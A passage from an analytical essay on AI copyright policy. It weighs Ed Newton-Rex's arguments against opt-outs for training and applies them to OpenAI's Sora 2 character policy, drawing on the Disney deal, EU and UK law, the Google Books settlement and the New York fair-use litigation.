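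Altman's post had praised Japan's "remarkable creative output" and the bond between users and Japanese content. At the end of October, the Japanese trade body CODA wrote to OpenAI, objecting to training without permission and asking the company to deal sincerely with CODA members' complaints about Sora 2's videos. It also argued that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance and that a company can't escape liability by responding to objections afterwards, a position close to Newton-Rex's own.

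Consent became an issue again in mid-October over videos of Martin Luther King Jr., which OpenAI paused after his family complained. On 17 October Newton-Rex called the company's announcement a "non-apology". His criticism was fair in at least one respect, because OpenAI had left other estates to ask for the same treatment. Two weeks after Altman's post, it was still applying an opt-out to the dead. That may also conflict with state law. Fortune (2025) reported that many American states let an estate control commercial use of a dead person's likeness, in some cases for up to 100 years.

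### The Disney deal and the end of Sora

The best support for Altman's claim that owners would want to take part came in December 2025, when Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for three years. They included Mickey Mouse, who had apparently been off limits at launch. However, Disney joined through a negotiated contract, and only after telling OpenAI that Disney didn't need to opt out. Its decision shows that a big owner could be interested in Altman's fan videos, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI needed to start without permission.

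The Disney deal lasted just over three months. On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the agreement had also ended. A source told Axios that neither company had paid the other any money. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the agreement consisted entirely of stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, instead of a cash licensing fee. There is little sign that copyright owners ever received a share of revenue, which Altman had promised "very soon".

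OpenAI probably shut down Sora for reasons other than copyright. The app used a great deal of computing power when OpenAI was short of it, and Axios notes that downloads had fallen 45% by January. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026) reports the Wall Street Journal's explanation that OpenAI wanted to focus on business customers and coding before a possible stock market listing.

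Disney told Axios that it would keep working with AI platforms that respected creators' rights. *奥特曼没实现的迪士尼梦，被张一鸣做了*, a column by 超聚焦 (2026) on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes an agreement that Disney made with TikTok in August 2026. The agreement lets TikTok's users make their own videos from footage of hundreds of Disney's films and series, starting with a trial in the United States. Because users edit existing footage, no AI model has to draw the characters.

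In *消息称 OpenAI 计划"复活"Sora*, 杨 (2026) summarises The Information's October 2026 report, *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. OpenAI was reportedly negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up that would turn it into a tool for professional filmmakers. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to run Sora at OpenAI. The two sides had not agreed terms, and it was unclear whether the start-up would get the model's weights, the learned numbers it needs to run Sora 2 itself.

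## His general case against opt-outs, and whether it fits characters

Ten months before Sora 2 came out, Newton-Rex gave ten reasons to reject opt-outs, all of them about training, in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024). AI companies and some governments were presenting training opt-outs as a compromise. He argued that such schemes don't work even when companies respect them, and would be unfair even if they did.

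### Why he thinks owners can't really opt out

The most common way to opt out of AI training is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists the pages crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should not visit. It covers only the sites a rights holder controls. A photographer can use it to block crawlers from her own site, but her picture may appear in an advertisement on somebody else's. A newspaper can't use it to block crawlers from screenshots of its articles that readers post on social media.

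An owner can instead attach the refusal to the work as metadata, information stored in the file itself. X removes metadata from images when people upload them, so those copies lose the refusal, and plain text can't hold metadata. In a shorter version for his blog, also called *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, Newton-Rex compares such a label to a note on an unlocked bike asking people not to steal it.

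Newton-Rex also considers a central register of works whose owners have opted out, which developers could compare with their training data using recognition software. He thinks the software would miss altered copies, bootleg concert recordings and works inside other works, such as the dialogue in a film.

Even with better tools, opting out would take owners a lot of work. Newton-Rex has put his own music on MySpace, Bebo, SoundCloud, Spotify and his website, published sheet music through two companies, and licensed pieces for events. He would have to track all of it down, then do the same for everything he publishes in future. New AI companies also keep launching crawlers, so a site that blocks every known crawler may still miss the next one.

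Opt-outs also come too late for models that developers have already trained. Newton-Rex says no opt-out scheme has made a company retrain its models without the opted-out works. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and was still offering it in November 2024. Developers also train new models on synthetic data, which older models generate, so a work can keep influencing new models even if developers never copy it again after the opt-out.

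### What low take-up shows

Newton-Rex's figures on opt-out rates date from 2023 and 2024. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found in July 2024 that 16% of the 100 most visited sites using its service blocked AI crawlers, as did 8.8% of the top 1,000. When the music library AudioSparx made a training deal with Stability AI, Newton-Rex's former employer, 10% of its members opted out.

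Creators' answers to polls are very different. In a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said AI developers must ask permission and 93% wanted payment. The blog version adds that 94% of visual artists in Britain wanted payment.

He says the gap exists because people don't realise they can opt out, which is true of some of them. For example, the online-course company Udemy gave its teachers a limited period to keep their courses out of AI training, and many heard about it only after it had ended.

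But the polls and the take-up figures cover different groups. Cloudflare counted websites, including those of businesses with little creative work to protect. AudioSparx's members were deciding about one licensed deal, and some of the 90% who stayed in may have liked it. Supporting a principle in a poll also takes less effort than filling in opt-out forms. Newton-Rex's own paper gives reasons besides ignorance for not opting out: some publishers worry that blocking AI crawlers will remove them from AI-powered search results, and some owners put off the decision because they don't understand the consequences.

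OpenAI has provided some evidence that indifference doesn't fully explain why few owners opt out. In its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), it warned the British government that most copyrighted data might become unavailable if owners could refuse collectively and "easily", which would be unlikely if most owners didn't care. OpenAI was arguing for looser rules, so its prediction doesn't prove what owners would do, but it does suggest that existing opt-outs attract few people partly because they are hard to use.

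Low take-up is therefore probably due to a mixture of owners not knowing about the opt-out, finding it too much work, and not minding the use, and Newton-Rex's figures don't show how much each contributes. Only the owners who don't mind lose nothing from an opt-out. Owners who have never heard of the rule haven't agreed to it, and neither have those who meant to object but didn't get round to it.

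His evidence on small owners is better. In Cloudflare's figures, 40% of the top ten sites blocked AI crawlers, compared with 2.98% of the top million. Smaller sites had somewhat less reason to block them, since AI crawlers had visited 80% of the top ten and only 39% of the top million. But the top ten were about thirteen times as likely to block crawlers and only about twice as likely to have been visited. Some of the remaining gap may come from big sites having more valuable material, but small sites' shortage of time and staff is an obvious explanation too.

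An example with invented numbers shows how much the default matters. Suppose 1,000 owners have one character each, and 10% of them respond to whatever rule a company adopts. Under an opt-out, 100 owners block their characters and the company can use the other 900. The company can use only 100 characters under an opt-in, because only 100 owners agree. The same number of owners respond in both cases, but the company gets nine times as many characters under the opt-out.

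Suppose 600 of 1,000 owners would rather keep their characters out, and 10% of each group acts on its preference. An opt-out lets the company use 540 characters against their owners' wishes, while an opt-in excludes 360 characters whose owners were willing. If only 300 owners were unwilling, the opt-in would produce more mistakes, excluding 630 willing owners' characters, while the opt-out would let the company use 270 against their owners' wishes. The case for opt-in therefore depends partly on using a character against its owner's wishes being worse than leaving out a willing owner. Another argument for opt-in is that it gives the company a reason to find and ask willing owners, whereas an opt-out gives it no reason to look for owners who might refuse.

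### Applying the arguments to Sora 2

The burden on owners is almost the same with Sora 2, because OpenAI refused blanket opt-outs. Owners have to list their characters one by one, which is quicker than finding every web page that shows them. But they would have to submit new requests for each new video generator with the same rule.

In 2025 Rasin, a law student at Berkeley, compared opt-out schemes for AI training with music licensing. A musician needs a licence before reusing part of another songwriter's work, but under an opt-out, songwriters would have to find every song that borrowed from theirs. The comparison fits Sora 2 better than it fits training, because SpongeBob appears in a finished clip much as a borrowed melody appears in a finished song, while a work in the training data may leave no recognisable trace in what the model produces.

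His point that few rights holders use opt-outs probably applies to characters too, though OpenAI does not appear to have published how many owners opted out of Sora 2. OpenAI gave studios little notice and apparently gave independent artists none, which would tend to reduce the number of opt-outs.

The harm is different for small owners. Far fewer users will ask for an unknown illustrator's character than for Pikachu, and the model may draw it badly. But the illustrator is also less likely to find clips that copy her character, and the filter is less likely to recognise it.

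Newton-Rex's argument about stray copies is much weaker for characters. OpenAI could keep SpongeBob out of videos by filtering finished clips, wherever the model learned what he looks like, so it didn't have to find every picture of him on the internet. For the same reason, it doesn't matter if those pictures have lost their metadata. Newton-Rex's doubts about recognition software still apply, since Sora's guardrails let some characters through, but the filter only has to recognise characters in videos OpenAI's own model has just made.

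The delay largely disappears too. Users reached Sora 2 through OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could block a character without retraining anything. If a company lets people download a model, those people can remove the filter, and Newton-Rex's point that nobody can recall such models applies in full. A later block also could not remove clips that users had already copied elsewhere.

An opt-out for characters is therefore more practical than one for training, but this does little to justify OpenAI's rule. If OpenAI could block a famous character on request, it could also have blocked that character before launch. It did block many of them within a week of launch.

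Newton-Rex accepts some opt-outs. In the blog version, he says they can make sense when failing to opt out does no harm, or sometimes when people get a clear chance to refuse, and he mentions organ donation, pension contributions and marketing emails. A marketing email can include an unsubscribe link, but character owners got no similar prompt to refuse use in Sora 2 unless OpenAI called them. Disney got a clear chance to refuse, but most small owners didn't, and an offensive clip could harm any of them.

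### The case for training without asking

Matthew Sag, an American law professor, thinks opt-in is impossible for training at the scale of the internet. In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, he argues that training data is enormously valuable as a whole but almost any single work in it is worth very little, so finding, negotiating with and paying each owner would usually cost more than the permission was worth. Organisations such as ASCAP already collect royalties for musicians, but Sag says paying a few million people is very different from paying hundreds of millions or billions.

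This is a serious objection to Newton-Rex's conclusion that opt-in is the only reasonable way forward for training. He could reply that a company unable to get permission should train on less, and Fairly Trained certifies models from developers that have. The objection is much weaker as a defense of OpenAI's rule on characters, because the owner of a famous character is usually easy to identify and the permission is worth a lot, as Disney's agreement with OpenAI showed.

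The European Union has put the training opt-out into law. Article 4 of its 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone, including companies, copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (analysing large collections by computer), unless the owner has expressly reserved the right. The AI Act later required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations. In his blog version, Newton-Rex calls this "a truly terrible piece of legislation" from the owners' point of view.

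Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a paper that Meta funded, defends the EU rule as balanced because developers avoid having to license every item and owners can still refuse. Biga concedes that the rule needs clear, standard refusals that computers can read, and adds that owners lose less than they might fear because copyright still applies to what a trained model generates. That last point counts against Sora 2's rule, which allowed famous characters in generated videos, where Biga expects copyright to protect their owners.

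Better technical standards could answer some of Newton-Rex's complaints. In a panel discussion published in *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), the lawyer Adam Rendle listed twelve qualities that a workable opt-out might need, such as being simple enough for the smallest creator and hard to strip from a file. Daan Archer described a system his company had built with music societies in Ireland and Finland. It links each recording to the composition inside it so that a refusal can cover both, which addresses one of the gaps Newton-Rex identified. But when the company phoned 180 AI developers, half didn't pick up. Archer said the system could also serve as an opt-in, since it already identifies who owns what. *Copyright and AI* (2025), from CREATe, an independent research centre at the University of Glasgow, also found opt-outs technically difficult and likely to raise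 costs.

OpenAI also dislikes training opt-outs, but for nearly the opposite reason. It told the British government that it wanted a broad exception allowing training on lawfully obtained copies even if owners objected, because it feared that only the richest companies could otherwise get enough data. OpenAI agreed with Newton-Rex that metadata gets stripped and that robots.txt is too crude to distinguish between files on a site, but it rejected his conclusion that developers should ask first. It also said that a model cannot "forget" what it has learned, so refusals should affect only future training.

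The same document makes OpenAI's Sora 2 policy harder to defend. In it, OpenAI urged the government to regulate outputs instead of training because "copyright owners are most directly harmed by infringing AI outputs", and proposed requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent such outputs. Seven months later, it launched Sora 2 with an opt-out for outputs. OpenAI had warned that strict filters might block lawful uses such as quotation, and it could say the same of parody. It had also argued that users who deliberately evade a filter should be liable for the result, but in Sora 2's first days users could generate SpongeBob without evading one. OpenAI had also told the government that owners would benefit from a "one stop shop" where one signal reached every developer, yet it wouldn't let a studio cover all its own characters with one request.

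### The Google Books settlement

An American court had considered a similar opt-out default long before generative AI. Google began scanning library books in 2004 and copied more than 12 million, many still in copyright, without asking the copyright holders. Authors and publishers sued, and in 2008 the two sides proposed a settlement, which they later revised. In *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, Chin (2011) quotes a legal scholar who said Google had "reversed the default copyright arrangement".

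The settlement would have let Google sell access to whole out-of-print books unless the copyright owners told it to stop, and would have given them 63% of the revenue. About 6,800 of the class, the owners bound by the deal, opted out. The lawyers defending the settlement said the class numbered in the hundreds of thousands or millions, and argued that there were few objections by comparison. If the class had only 200,000 members, 3.4% opted out. Judge Chin refused to approve the deal and urged the parties to make it opt-in.

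His decision is a useful precedent on defaults, but its legal reach is limited. As Mondaq's *Court Rejects Google Books Settlement* explains, he found that the arrangement for future sales went beyond what class action rules allowed. He did not rule that every opt-out infringes copyright. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that Google's scanning and display of short excerpts were fair use, so Google did not need permission for either.

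The settlement itself is a closer comparison with Sora 2. It would have let Google analyse in-print books, but Google would have needed the owner's permission before showing any of their text. Training is roughly like the analysis, and putting SpongeBob in a video is more like the display. SpongeBob is also like an in-print book, since his owner still earns money from him. On that comparison, even a settlement that Chin thought went too far would have given owners more protection than OpenAI's opt-out did.

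### Britain and the New York cases

The British government proposed an opt-out rule for AI training in December 2024 as its preferred option. Most of the 11,520 responses rejected it, and Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) put support at 3%. Campaigners had circulated template answers, so the responses are a poor measure of public opinion. Creators called the opt-out impractical, while some AI companies objected that it was stricter than the rules elsewhere. Google wanted to keep the opt-out but amend it, according to Press Gazette.

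On 18 March 2026 the UK government dropped its preference for an opt-out. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributed the change to strong opposition, gaps in the evidence and rapid changes in AI and in other countries' laws. Newton-Rex had campaigned for this result, but he did not get a new law requiring opt-in. The government left copyright law unchanged and promised to gather more evidence. In an October letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), the chair of the Commons culture committee, Caroline Dinenage, complained that ministers had yet to say what regulatory action they would take. That month, International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported on a leaked Australian plan for an opt-out.

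In the United States, a ruling that training is fair use could make the argument about training defaults largely irrelevant, because developers wouldn't need permission to train and any opt-out they offered would be voluntary. Judge Sidney Stein in New York is considering whether training is fair use in a group of cases that the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the question without a trial. He has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Midjourney supports OpenAI, and the talent agency WME supports the authors and publishers.

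The American government has also taken OpenAI's side. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the government told Stein in a brief that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability. Stein doesn't have to follow the brief. A year earlier, Newton-Rex had criticised a tech lobby group for asking President Trump to arrange this kind of intervention. The brief makes his complaint look stronger, although there is no evidence that the group's request led to it.

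The cases concern books and news articles, not Sora. Even some who accept OpenAI's argument about training don't extend it to output. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes a filing in which the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, says training was probably fair use but ChatGPT's reproduction of web pages in its answers probably isn't. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright.

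The two sides in New York had finished their written arguments by late November. Stein still has to hold a hearing before he rules, according to The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).
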